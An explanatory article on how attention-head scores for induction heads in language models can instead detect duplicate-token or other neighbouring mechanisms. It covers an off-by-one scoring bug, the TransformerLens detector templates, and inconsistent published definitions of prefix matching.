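# When a score for induction heads detects a neighboring mechanism instead

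## Attention heads, induction and the scores that detect them

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that explains a neural network's behavior by the computations inside it. In language models, much of this work concerns attention heads, units that carry information from earlier parts of a text to later ones. A model of moderate size has about a thousand heads, too many to study one by one, so researchers usually start by computing a score for how strongly each head shows a chosen pattern. They then label the highest-scoring heads and study them more closely.

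The induction head is probably the best-known kind of attention head. It continues a sequence that has occurred before. For example, if "Mrs Dursley" appears early in a story, the head makes "Dursley" more likely the next time "Mrs" comes up. The standard score for induction heads takes little compute, but it can detect a neighboring mechanism instead. This may be a head that supplies the induction head with information, a head that only resembles an induction head, or a head that goes through an induction stage early in training and later does something else.

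### Where a head looks and what it writes

A transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next token from the ones so far. At every position it holds a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that initially encodes the token at that position. Each layer reads these vectors and adds the result of its computation to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel that does no computing itself. Whatever a layer adds to the stream stays available to every later layer unless some component deletes it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into logits, one number for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher its probability.

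Most transformers alternate between attention layers, which move information between positions, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each position on its own. Each attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel and add their outputs separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 attention layers with 12 heads each.

Write $x_i$ for the residual-stream vector at position $i$. A head then computes two things:

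$$a_{i,j}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\left(x_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_j\right),\qquad \text{output}_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{i,j}\,W_{OV}\,x_j$$

The QK circuit computes the first expression. It is named for the head's query and key matrices, which combine into $W_{QK}$. The current position $i$ supplies a query, and each position $j$ up to and including $i$ supplies a key. The softmax function converts the strengths of the matches into weights that add up to 1 for each query position, so $a_{i,j}$ is the fraction of the head's attention at $i$ that goes to $j$. The second expression belongs to the OV (output and value) circuit, which determines what the head adds to the residual stream at $i$ for each position it attends to.

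The two circuits use separate weights, and Elhage and colleagues give an example in which this separation causes a mistake. Suppose a head in a one-layer model helps to complete both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay". It attends back to "keep" from either "in" or "at". What it writes depends only on "keep", so it must promote both "mind" and "bay" in both cases, including the mistaken "keep ... in bay". A score based only on attention weights misses what a head writes, which can differ between two heads that attend to the same token.

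Attention heads affect heads in later layers through the residual stream. Each head reads and writes only a small part of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so it can leave information at a position for a later head without disturbing much else. The later head may use that information in its queries, keys or values. Induction depends mainly on using it in the keys, which Elhage and colleagues call K-composition.

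### Two heads that complete a pattern

Take a text with the pattern [A][B] ... [A], where A is "Mrs" and B is "Dursley" (treated here as one token). Completing it with B takes two heads in different layers:

1. At the first B, a previous-token head attends one position back, to A. It copies A's identity into the residual stream at B's position, which now carries a mark meaning "the token before this one was A".
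2. When A comes up again, an induction head in a later layer forms a query from it.
3. The induction head's keys read the marks that the previous-token head left. The query for A therefore matches the key at B's position, and the attention goes to B.
4. The induction head's OV circuit copies B, raising its logit, and the model becomes more likely to predict B.

The third step doesn't depend on which token B is, but the fourth depends only on that. If A has not occurred before, the induction head attends to the first token of the text and writes very little. The rule works for any A and B, which is useful but sometimes misleading. For example, in the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, a model gets worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter" once it has acquired induction heads, because every earlier "Mrs" was followed by "Dursley".

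A single ordinary attention layer cannot do this. In the first layer, the vector at B's position holds only B itself, so nothing there can match a query for A. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested this reasoning by letting each head mix the key at every position with the key one position earlier, in a learned proportion, which builds in the function of a previous-token head. One-layer models normally show little in-context learning, by which Olsson and colleagues mean that tokens late in a long text become easier to predict than early ones. With mixed keys, one-layer models developed it, and deeper models developed it earlier in training.

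Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested the two-head account in a replication that appears alongside Olsson and colleagues' paper. In two-layer models without MLPs, his group replaced each head's attention with an idealized version and measured how much of the increase in loss from removing the head this avoided. For the previous-token head, perfect attention to the previous token avoided 99% of the increase. For the induction head, a rule that attended to exact [A][B] ... [A] matches, and otherwise to the first token, avoided about 65%. Adding matches on two preceding tokens avoided another 10%. So even in very small models, the textbook rule only partly explains how the induction head reduces loss.

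The duplicate-token head attends from the second A to the first A, one position before the induction head's target. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found heads of this kind while studying how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Two heads attended from the second "John" to the first. One of them is in the model's first layer, so it cannot depend on any earlier head. Its query for a token matches the key of the same token. Such a head can pass on the fact that a token has occurred before, and where, but not which token followed it, because that token is one position later.

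### Three attention scores in one notation

The usual test sequence is a block of $N$ random tokens shown twice, so that positions $1$ to $N$ hold the first copy and positions $N+1$ to $2N$ the second. With $a_{i,j}$ for the attention weight as before, the scores are:

$$\text{previous-token}=\frac{1}{2N-1}\sum_{i=2}^{2N}a_{i,\,i-1}$$

$$\text{duplicate-token}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}a_{N+k,\,k}$$

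$$\text{prefix-matching}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}a_{N+k,\,k+1}$$

In the last two, $k$ counts positions within the block, so $N+k$ is the query position in the second copy. Each score is an average share of attention and lies between 0 and 1. The third formula is equivalent to the one that Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, apply to models of seven to nine billion parameters, with $N=1{,}000$. Its sum stops one position early because the last token of the first copy has no successor inside that copy. Wang and colleagues used $N=100$, so their targets lie 1, 100 and 99 positions back. For the sequence A B C D E A B C D E, with the second B (position 7) as the query position, the targets are:

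| Score | Target position | Token there |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 6 | A (second copy) |
| Duplicate-token | 2 | B (first copy) |
| Prefix-matching | 3 | C (first copy) |

In a plot of attention weights with queries as rows and keys as columns, each kind of head appears as a diagonal stripe. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) reports these stripes in a small two-layer model. For a repeated block of length $K$, the first layer attended one step back and the second layer attended $K-1$ steps back.

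Because the attention shares from one position add up to 1, a head with a prefix-matching score near 1 must have a duplicate-token score near 0, and vice versa. Yet in code the two scores differ only by a "+1" in an index. Published descriptions also differ on which token is the prefix-matching target.

Laboratories compute head scores in different ways. Olsson and colleagues repeat a block of 25 tokens four times, put a start token in front and average over ten sequences, so a token in the fourth copy has three earlier targets instead of one. They measure the previous-token score on ordinary training text. In *HeadVis*, a tool for inspecting heads, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) compute the induction score on ordinary text and call it a proxy metric. Heads that score 0.6 in different groups' work may therefore be rather different.

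### Why the tokens are random

On ordinary text, several mechanisms can lead to the same prediction. A model trained on thousands of instances of "Barack Obama" will predict "Obama" after "Barack" whether or not the name appeared earlier in the text. Some heads also copy earlier tokens just because they could plausibly come next. Elhage and colleagues found many such heads in one-layer models, where induction is impossible. By their measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one of these models were copying.

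In a repeated sequence of random tokens, no token makes another more likely, so the only useful guide to the next token in the second copy is what followed in the first. Olsson and colleagues say they chose this design because it excludes heads that attend to tokens that could plausibly come next.

A drawback of using a repeated string of random tokens is that it resembles almost nothing in the training data. A head that does something complex on real prose may have only the repetition to respond to in such a string.

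### The copying score

The prefix-matching score depends only on the QK circuit. The OV circuit determines whether the head also promotes the token it attends to, and the copying score measures this. Olsson and colleagues run the model on 25 random tokens and convert the head's output directly into logits, bypassing later layers. They subtract the average logit, set negative values to zero so that only increases count, and compute the fraction of the total increase that goes to the attended token. After rescaling, the score runs from −1, for a head that raises only other tokens, to 1, for a head that raises only the token it attends to. They later noted that they had mistakenly omitted the start token, and that without one, some heads that do match prefixes on real data get anomalously low scores.

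Wang and colleagues instead measure how far the head's output points toward the logit of the expected next token. Elhage and colleagues use the weights to compute the eigenvalues of the OV circuit. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits. They warn that a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens, so they treat the measure as strong evidence of copying but not proof.

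Requiring heads to pass the copying test as well as the prefix-matching test rules out many of them. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) applies both tests to the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and counts a head as an induction head only if it exceeds the 95th percentile on each. About 51 heads pass each test by construction, but only seven pass both, so more than forty of the strongest prefix matchers miss the cutoff for copying. If the two scores were unrelated, two or three heads would be expected to pass both by chance. Relative cutoffs exaggerate the mismatch somewhat, and Olsson and colleagues found that heads with high prefix-matching scores tend to copy. Still, attention alone is weak evidence that a head performs induction. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), a search for the training examples that promote induction worked worse when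 it used prefix matching alone than when it used a measure of the whole head.

### Two definitions of an induction head

The term "induction head" originally named a mechanism. Elhage and colleagues analyzed a two-layer model with no MLP layers and found second-layer heads whose keys used the output of a previous-token head. If this account was right, the part of the QK circuit that runs through the previous-token head should favor identical tokens, and the OV circuit should copy. Both properties appear as positive eigenvalues, and all the model's induction heads were at the extreme high end of both measures. Elhage and colleagues considered whether the test was circular, since they had picked these heads for their strong K-composition. They answered that a strong connection need not be positive. They later found that a bug had hidden some connections between heads, and that two of the induction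 heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

Less than three months later, Olsson and colleagues, a group that included most of the same researchers, changed the definition. They conceded that the first paper had been vague about what counted as an induction head. They also wanted to study 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters, most of them with MLP layers, which make the weights much harder to analyze. So they defined an induction head by its behavior on a repeated random sequence. The head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one, and its output raises that token's logit. They found good agreement between these behavioral scores and measures taken from the weights, but compared them only in small models.

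A head that has the two-head mechanism will show the behavior, but other mechanisms can produce it too. A head gets a high prefix-matching score whenever $x_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_j$ is large at the right $j$. The vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$ contain everything that all earlier layers have written at those positions, so the score does not identify which earlier components made the product large. A previous-token head can make it large, and so can heads that match longer prefixes or, in GPT-2, a route that uses position information. Models with dozens of layers have more candidates, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the mechanism in larger models with MLPs as more complex than the two-head circuit.

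Writers still confuse the two meanings of "induction head". *Some common confusion about induction heads*, a post by a researcher who had spent six months on interpretability at Redwood Research, says that texts often introduce induction heads as the two-head circuit and then call them important because they may account for most in-context learning. The first claim is about the mechanism in toy models, while the second is about heads that pass a behavioral test in large ones. The post gives the example of a head in layer 28 of a ten-billion-parameter model, whose response to random tokens doesn't reveal how it works. The glossary by Neel Nanda, who co-wrote both papers, separates the two meanings by using "induction circuit" for the mechanism and "induction head" for a head with the behavior.

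The post also argues that a head's behavior on random tokens reveals little about its behavior on natural text. A head with a high score may do something richer there and use induction only when nothing else is available. Luger and colleagues, after inspecting heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, likewise found that narrow tests seldom predict what a head does across ordinary data. Low scores can mislead too. In a reply below the post, its author reports that some heads in GPT-2 small score low for induction yet depend heavily on distant context, judging by how much the model's predictions suffer when random text replaces that context.

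### From a score to a causal role

To find out what a head contributes, researchers ablate it, which means removing its output and measuring how much worse the model performs. The simplest form of ablation sets the output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later layers rely on the output's average value, so they replaced the output with an average over related sentences. Olsson and colleagues mostly used a version that keeps all later attention weights as they were before the ablation. A previous-token head contributes to induction mainly by changing where a later head attends, so this version leaves its main contribution in place.

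Patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with the corresponding activation from another run. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on a sentence like the one about Mary and John, ran it again with unrelated names, and inserted one head's output from the second run into the first. Their version, path patching, makes the swap only along the direct connections from that head to chosen later components. If the model's preference for the right name drops, those connections carried information that the prediction depended on. Ablation shows that a head matters on some task, and path patching can also show which later components it works through.

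Bajaj and colleagues combined a score with ablation. They gave each model 500 shuffled common words followed by a repeat of one word from the middle, and recorded the probability the model gave to the word that had followed it in the list. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that probability was 0.0042 with the highest-scoring head removed and 0.0002 with the top hundred removed. Removing a hundred random low-scoring heads raised the probability in all but one of the models they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which hardly showed the effect to begin with, the probability stayed near 0.0006 throughout.

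For Qwen this is decent evidence that the high-scoring heads, as a group, support ordered recall. It doesn't show which of the hundred heads were responsible or how they contributed. The scores also look odd. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most heads scored about the same, with a mean of 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Taken at face value, this means a typical head puts almost a third of its attention on one token in a prompt of 2,000, whereas Olsson and colleagues saw a clear subset of heads stand apart from the rest. If the scores are this similar, being in the top hundred means little by itself, and the argument depends on the ablation.

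When does a high score justify a claim about a head's causal role? A causal role is what a head contributes to the model's output and through which later components. A prefix-matching score is an average of attention weights on an artificial text. Even the score's name can mislead. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses "induction score" for the attention paid to the earlier copy of the current token, which its appendix describes as the duplicate-token pattern.

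## A scoring script that measured the repeated token instead of the one after it

The same mix-up can happen in code, where it is easier to miss. A programmer working alone tried to reproduce the findings of Olsson and colleagues in GPT-2 small, using about 300 lines of Python and no interpretability library. The script fed the model a block of random tokens twice, computed a score for each attention head and ranked the heads. In the project's README, the programmer reported that the script had recovered all five of the model's known induction heads.

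Two hours after releasing the script, the programmer realized that its scoring formula was off by one position. The result was labeled an induction score, but the formula measured attention to the earlier copy of the current token, which is a duplicate-token score. Induction requires attention to the token after that copy.

### Eight tokens and three targets

Code usually counts positions from zero. If the block is a b c d, its length $N$ is 4, the sequence a b c d a b c d fills positions 0 to 7, and the second copy starts at position 4. Take the second b, at position 5, as the query position. A previous-token head attends to position 4, the a just before it. A duplicate-token head attends to position 1, the first b. An induction head attends to position 2, the c that followed the first b, because c is also what comes next in the second copy. The full set of targets for the second copy is:

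| Query position | Previous-token target | Duplicate-token target | Induction target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (a) | 3 (d) | 0 (a) | 1 (b) |
| 5 (b) | 4 (a) | 1 (b) | 2 (c) |
| 6 (c) | 5 (b) | 2 (c) | 3 (d) |
| 7 (d) | 6 (c) | 3 (d) | 4 (a) |

For a query position $q$, the three targets are $q-1$, $q-N$ and $q-N+1$. The last target has an extra 1 because the induction head attends to a position $j$ whose predecessor, at $j-1$, matches the token at $q$. The matching token is at $q-N$, so $j-1=q-N$ and $j=q-N+1$.

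The faulty script used $q-N$. In this example it would read the attention weights for the pairs (5, 1), (6, 2) and (7, 3), which all belong to the duplicate-token column. The corrected script reads (4, 1), (5, 2) and (6, 3). Both scripts use target positions 1 to 3, so the mistake is visible only when each target is listed with its query position.

The corrected script leaves out the last query position, as does the prefix-matching formula given earlier. That query still has a valid induction target, position 4, because an a follows the first d. The script used blocks of 32 tokens, so omitting one pair makes little difference.

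A head with a perfect score on the faulty measure would attend from the second b to the first b, so it would not continue the sequence. If it copied that token, the model would become more likely to write b again instead of c.

The faulty formula is easy to write because $q-N$ is correct if $q$ is the position of the token the model is about to predict. At position 5, the model predicts the token at position 6, and $6-4=2$. But each row of an attention pattern corresponds to the position where the model makes the prediction, which is one earlier. Confusing the two positions turns an induction score into a duplicate-token score.

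### How the programmer found the error

The project's tests passed because the programmer had written them from the same wrong formula as the code. They confirmed only that the code did what the programmer intended, so they could not catch the error in the formula.

The programmer found the error while documenting the next version and working through an example by hand. The draft treated the token at position $N+1$ as a, the first token of the block, and gave position 1 as the head's target, which matched the code. The programmer then asked why position 1 was the target. In the eight-token sequence, position $N+1$ is position 5, which holds b. Position 1 would be the induction target if the current token were a, but for b it is just the earlier copy of the same token.

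Writing down which token was at each position, not just the position numbers, helped reveal the mistake in the code. The programmer concluded that writing about code is a more reliable check than testing it, but this seems too general, because the first draft of the explanation contained the same mistake.

A clear definition also helps. In a comment alongside Olsson and colleagues' paper, Tom Lieberum restates their two conditions for an induction head, attention and copying, in terms of the previous [B]. A head that attends to the earlier [A] fails the attention condition and has no obvious way to meet the copying condition.

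A separate copying score would not have exposed the mistake, because a head that attends to the earlier b and promotes b can score well on it. That head would then pass both the mislabeled attention test and the copying test without ever predicting c.

### The corrected scores and the original claim

For the corrected run, the programmer averaged the scores over ten trials. The names below give the layer and then the head, both counted from zero. The last column, 1 minus the score, is the average share of attention that a head gives to all other positions combined.

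| Head | Corrected score | Left for all other positions |
|---|---|---|
| L5H5 | 0.927 | 0.07 |
| L7H10 | 0.897 | 0.10 |
| L6H9 | 0.887 | 0.11 |
| L5H1 | 0.856 | 0.14 |
| L7H2 | 0.810 | 0.19 |
| L10H7 | 0.545 | 0.45 |

The first five are the five heads on the programmer's list of known induction heads, and the score then drops sharply.

These numbers make the original claim puzzling. L5H5 puts about 93% of its attention on the induction target, so the earlier copy of the current token can receive at most about 7%. The faulty version averaged over a slightly different set of query positions, which could add about three percentage points. So on the same sequences, L5H5 could not have scored much above 0.10 with the faulty formula, and none of the five heads could have scored above about 0.22, while a real duplicate-token head could score close to 1.

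The programmer's write-up doesn't include the faulty version's ranking, so we can't tell how the script arrived at five out of five. The claim could still have been true. The corrected version counts a known head as recovered if it ranks in the top ten, and if only a few of GPT-2 small's 144 heads attend much to duplicates, a head with a score of 0.05 or 0.10 might rank that high. The claim could also have been wrong. Either way, the count of recovered heads didn't show the most useful warning, which was how low their scores must have been.

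If first-layer heads led the faulty ranking, that alone should have raised doubts, because a first-layer head can detect duplicates but cannot perform induction by the two-head route. The five known heads are in layers 5 to 7 of a model with layers numbered 0 to 11. This fits Lieberum's finding that potential induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, another family of public models, mostly start around the middle layers.

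The corrected result is much more convincing. The programmer reports that different random seeds move the scores by a few percent but leave the ranking stable, and that removing the five heads damaged the model's predictions in the second copy far more than removing five heads from later layers. The list of known heads is a weakness because the programmer credits it to "multiple Transformer Circuits posts" without saying how those posts identified the heads. If the posts used the same kind of attention score, the match with the list is good evidence that the new code computes that score correctly, but not independent evidence about what the heads do.

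It is also unclear where the list of induction heads should end. The heads ranked sixth to tenth score between 0.44 and 0.55. A head that spread its attention evenly over all available positions would score about 0.02, so these heads also strongly favor the induction target. The gap after the fifth head is a convenient cutoff, but the scores don't show that the next five heads do something different.

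### A test for the old target

The programmer also added a regression test, which fails if a known bug comes back. The test needs no language model because it feeds the scoring function an artificial attention pattern, with all the weight on the old target, $q-N$, and checks that the score is 0. In the eight-token example, this pattern would put all of position 5's attention on position 1, all of position 6's on position 2, and so on. The corrected function returns 0 because it reads different entries, while the faulty one would have returned 1.

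By itself, the test rules out only this one mistake. A function that read one position too far to the right would also return 0, as would one that always returned 0. Adding a second pattern, with all the weight on $q-N+1$, and requiring it to score 1 would catch both. But someone still has to work out the right target independently of the code, which is where the project's original tests failed.

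### When a duplicate-token head is part of induction

In GPT-2, the heads that the faulty formula favored may do more than resemble induction heads. Olsson and colleagues report evidence of a second way to perform induction in this model, which they call "pointer arithmetic". GPT-2 adds information about each token's position to the residual stream, and the second route depends on it. In the eight-token sequence it would work as follows:

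1. At the second b, an earlier head attends to the first b, as a duplicate-token head does.
2. This head copies the first b's position, 1, into the residual stream at the second b.
3. The induction head uses this information in its query and shifts it forward by one, so that it attends to position 2.
4. It copies the c it finds there.

In the usual circuit, the keys carry information about which token came before. Here the query carries a position, and the model adds 1 to it, which is the offset the script left out. Olsson and colleagues could not study this mechanism in their own models because those models don't add position information to the residual stream. For GPT-2, they say only that they have seen evidence of it.

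If GPT-2 small does use this route, some of the heads at the top of a duplicate-token ranking pass information to its induction heads, and removing them would make the model worse at continuing the repeated block. A programmer who removed the heads on the faulty list might have taken this result as confirmation that they were induction heads.

### One shifted column

Most researchers don't need to write the scoring formula themselves, because the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* includes one in its search for induction heads in GPT-2 small. The notebook introduces TransformerLens, Neel Nanda's library for mechanistic interpretability. Nanda repeats a block of 50 random tokens. The token after the current token's earlier copy is $50-1=49$ places back, so a head's induction score is its average attention to the position 49 places back. A duplicate-token head would attend 50 places back.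 For the programmer's blocks of 32 tokens, the corresponding distances are 31 and 32.

Before scoring any heads, Nanda plots the model's loss at each position. The predictions go from very poor to very good at the halfway point, where the repetition begins. The plot is a useful check that the model can perform induction, but it contains no information about individual heads, so it would look the same even if the scoring formula were wrong.

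The library also has a more general head detector, which finds the targets from the tokens themselves and needs no fixed distance. It compares each head's attention with a template, a square grid that has a row for every query position and a column for every position the head might attend to. A 1 marks an expected target, and every other entry is 0. By default, the score is the share of the head's total attention that falls on the 1s. The source code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/head_detector.py* (2026) builds the three templates as follows:

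- **Previous-token:** It places a 1 directly to the left of the diagonal in every row after the first, so that each position points to the one before it.
- **Duplicate-token:** It compares every token with every other and marks identical pairs. It then clears the diagonal, because every token is identical to itself, and keeps only pairs in which the target comes before the query position.
- **Induction:** It takes the finished duplicate-token template, shifts everything one column to the right and fills the first column with zeros.

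For the sequence a b c d a b c d, the duplicate-token template has 1s at (4, 0), (5, 1), (6, 2) and (7, 3). The shift moves them to (4, 1), (5, 2), (6, 3) and (7, 4). These are the induction targets in the first table, including the one the programmer's script leaves out.

The shift is therefore the only operation that separates the two labels. Without it, the function would still run and return a number for every head under the name "induction head", but it would rank duplicate-token heads highest. An automated check that the code runs would not reveal the problem. According to the same page, the library's tests execute 96% of the statements in this file, but that figure measures how much of the code the tests run, not whether the targets are right. The programmer's tests could have executed every line of the faulty script and still passed.

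Because the detector compares tokens, it also works on text with irregular repetition. If a token has several earlier copies, its row contains several 1s, and the score adds up the attention to all of them. If the same token occurs twice in a row, the induction target of the second copy is its own position, because the second copy is the token that followed the first. This rarely happens in a block of random tokens, but it can happen in ordinary text. A head that mostly attends to its own position would then get some credit for induction, unless the user turns on the option to ignore attention to the current token.

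Users can also supply their own template instead of one of the three names, according to the TransformerLens documentation page *transformer_lens.head_detector module*. The detector checks that the template is square, has the right size and contains no targets later than the query position. A template with its 1s in the duplicate-token column passes all three checks, even if the user meant to search for induction heads.

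## Published definitions that point to different tokens

Several published descriptions of the prefix-matching score contain the same kind of mistake as the programmer's script. Readers who know what an induction head does can easily miss it because they fill in the right target themselves. Someone who implements the score from the description alone may measure something else.

In the sequence a b c d a b c d, a definition applied to the second b might refer to the a just before the earlier b, the earlier b itself, or the c after it, which is the induction target.

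### A correction that introduced an error

Olsson and colleagues define prefix matching in two sentences. According to the first, in the current version of their paper, the head attends to earlier tokens that were "followed by the current and/or recent tokens". In the example, that token is a, because b follows it. According to the second sentence, the head attends to the token that induction would suggest comes next, which is c.

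The paper's original definition, published in March 2022, correctly referred to "tokens that were preceded by the current token". The change log for September 20, 2022 lists this phrase as an error and gives "preceded" or "were followed by" as the replacements, in two places. But in the pattern [A][B] ... [A] → [B], the current token is A and the head should attend to B, which comes after the earlier A, so only the original wording fits. The new wording would fit if B came immediately before the second A, as in [A][B][A]. This may explain the mistake, but the change log gives no reason.

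The other replacement seems to be in the appendix, where the instructions for computing the score now refer to the tokens "that preceded the same token in earlier repeats". In the example, this is again the a. Shortly before that, Olsson and colleagues explain that a head that passes both of their tests is an induction head because it "attends to previous instances of the present token" and raises the logit of the token that followed. Taken literally, this description says the head attends to the earlier b. So the same paper describes each of the three candidates.

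The words "and/or recent" cover induction heads that match several preceding tokens instead of one, as a footnote explains. The target in a repeated block is the same either way, since "c" follows both "b" and "a b".

### What Olsson and colleagues probably measured

There is good evidence that the score itself used the right token. Olsson and colleagues checked it against a second measure, which they computed from the weights of small models without MLPs. For a given head, and for each head in an earlier layer, they formed the matrix

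$$M=W_E^{\top}\,W_{QK}\,W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}}\,W_E$$

where $W_E$ converts tokens into vectors. The entry $M_{s,t}$ is the strength of the match between a query from token $s$ and a key at a position where the earlier head has written token $t$. They weighted each matrix by how much the earlier head attends to the previous token, added the matrices up and took the trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries $M_{t,t}$.

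A large positive trace means that a query from A tends to match positions where a previous-token head has written A. These positions come just after an earlier A, so the head attends to B. The prefix-matching score correlated well with this trace. If the score had measured attention to the earlier A or to the token before it, the heads with the largest traces should have scored low, because they would have attended mostly to B.

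The two-head circuit also cannot do what the current wording describes. In that circuit, the key carries a mark about a neighboring token. But in this kind of transformer, a position receives no information from later positions, so no head can mark the position before the earlier A as "followed by A". A model might attend to that position by some other route, but this would be of little use, since copying the token there would not continue the sequence.

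### A score defined by the earlier copy

The definition in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), by Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, is harder to resolve. They credit their prefix-matching score to Olsson and colleagues, but define it as the attention from the second A to the first A in [A][B] ... [A], which is a duplicate-token score. They name the same target again when they describe the measurement, so this is not a single typing error.

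They generated 10,000 random sequences of 128 tokens. Each had one A in the first half and another in the second half, with a B directly after the first A and no A or B in any other position. This design suggests that they meant to measure attention to B. For a duplicate-token score, any token could follow the first A, so there would be no reason to exclude B from the rest of the sequence.

Their other results also fit induction better. The model had two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs, and they trained it for 50,000 steps. They divided the training into stages using the local learning coefficient, a number that is lower when there are more ways to change the weights without changing the loss. Plateaus in this number marked the boundaries between stages:

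| Training steps | Main change they found |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learns which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | It starts to use position information and learns common short sequences |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads form in the first layer |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form in the second layer, and in-context learning improves |
| 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

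The previous-token heads came first, as the induction circuit requires, although their scores kept rising in the fourth stage. A duplicate-token head doesn't need a previous-token head, so it could form before one does. In-context learning improved in the same stage that prefix-matching scores rose, as induction would also predict. But that stage lasted 8,500 steps, so the two changes could have separate causes.

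The composition scores are more specific. Hoogland and colleagues measured K-composition as

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}\,W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_F\,\lVert W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}}\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result is high if the later head's keys depend heavily on what the earlier head writes. The future previous-token and induction heads began to compose in the second stage, before the attention patterns showed an induction circuit. An induction head needs this connection and a duplicate-token head doesn't. Unlike the trace, however, this measure has no sign and doesn't compare tokens, so it shows that the second head reads from the first without showing that it looks for a matching token.

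The best evidence comes from a follow-up on the same model by an overlapping group. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, replaced each head's output with its average and searched 100,000 training samples for the 1,000 predictions that worsened most. They counted a prediction as induction only if the correct next token was the second B and the token that received the most attention was the first B. The two second-layer heads that the earlier paper had called induction heads also qualified as induction heads by this test.

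The test used ordinary text and included only the predictions for which each head mattered most. It also checked for induction first, so a prediction that fitted two patterns counted as induction. Still, its target is B, and a head that often attends mainly to B is unlikely to be a duplicate-token head.

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues also found that the two heads formed several thousand steps apart. When they removed one head, in-context learning still improved, at about the time the other head formed. This connects each head to in-context learning more closely than a shared training stage does.

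In the other half of the circuit, the same appendix wrongly gives the second A, instead of the first, as the target of the previous-token head.

Together, these results make it likely that Hoogland and colleagues measured attention to B and described it wrongly. If they did measure attention to the first A, the prefix-matching curves would be mislabeled, but the composition scores, the improvement in in-context learning and the later ablation test would not depend on those curves.

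### Definitions that leave no doubt

*Some common confusion about induction heads*, the post that separates the two meanings of the term, contains the same slip. It defines prefix matching as attention to the first occurrence of A, but copying as an increase in the logit of B. A commenter asked whether an [A] in the post should be a [B], and the author agreed and reported fixing it. A mirror of the post still has [A] in the definition, so the author may have fixed a different sentence.

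In the prose of *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) describe prefix matching and copying together as searching for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying "its suffix". A reader who took prefix matching to mean only the search, and copying to cover the suffix, might write a duplicate-token score. The scoring algorithm in their appendix prevents this misreading by adding one to the position of the earlier copy. *Interpretability in the Wild* is equally clear, since a distance of 99 places in a repeated block of 100 tokens leads to the token after the earlier copy.

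For the second b in a b c d a b c d, the descriptions give these targets:

| Source | Description | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues, March 2022 | Preceded by the current token | c |
| Olsson and colleagues, since September 2022 | Followed by the current token | a |
| Olsson and colleagues, second sentence | What induction suggests comes next | c |
| Hoogland and colleagues | First instance of [A] | b |
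| *Some common confusion about induction heads* | First occurrence of [A] | b |
| Bansal and colleagues, algorithm | Position of the earlier copy plus one | c |
| *Interpretability in the Wild* | Block length minus one, counted back | c |

Bansal and colleagues applied their score to all 4,608 heads of OPT-66B, an open model from Meta. Only a small group scored high, all in the upper half of the model. They then ranked the heads by importance for 14 language tasks and removed the least important ones first. The remaining heads kept most of the model's total prefix-matching score until about 40% of the heads had been removed, whereas the total copying score fell steadily from the start. So the heads that mattered least for the tasks contributed little to prefix matching but did contribute to copying. This correlation across many heads doesn't show that induction made the important heads useful.

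### Averaging or adding up the earlier copies

Researchers who agree on what counts as a target can still disagree about how to combine several targets. Olsson and colleagues show each block four times, so a token can have up to three earlier targets. They say to average all the attention entries that go to these targets.

A perfect induction head would score only 0.5 under this rule. Across the second, third and fourth copies, each token in the block has $1+2+3=6$ matching entries. The head has only three units of attention to distribute among them, because its attention at each of the three query positions adds up to 1. The average is therefore $3/6$. More generally, a block shown $R$ times has $R(R-1)/2$ matching entries per token and $R-1$ units of attention, so the highest possible average is

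$$\frac{R-1}{R(R-1)/2}=\frac{2}{R}$$

Olsson and colleagues report scores of up to 0.94 in a table of heads that copy more abstract patterns. If those scores came from the four-copy test, they cannot be plain averages over all matching entries.

The natural alternative is to sum the attention to all earlier targets at each query position and then average over query positions, but other rules would also allow a score of 0.94. The table below gives the scores of two perfect induction heads on four copies. The first divides its attention equally among all the targets, and the second attends only to the most recent one.

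| Scoring rule | Equal attention | Most recent only |
|---|---|---|
| Average every matching entry | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Add up targets, average over copies 2–4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Add up targets, average over all four copies | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Count only the most recent target | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Count only the oldest target | 0.61 | 0.33 |

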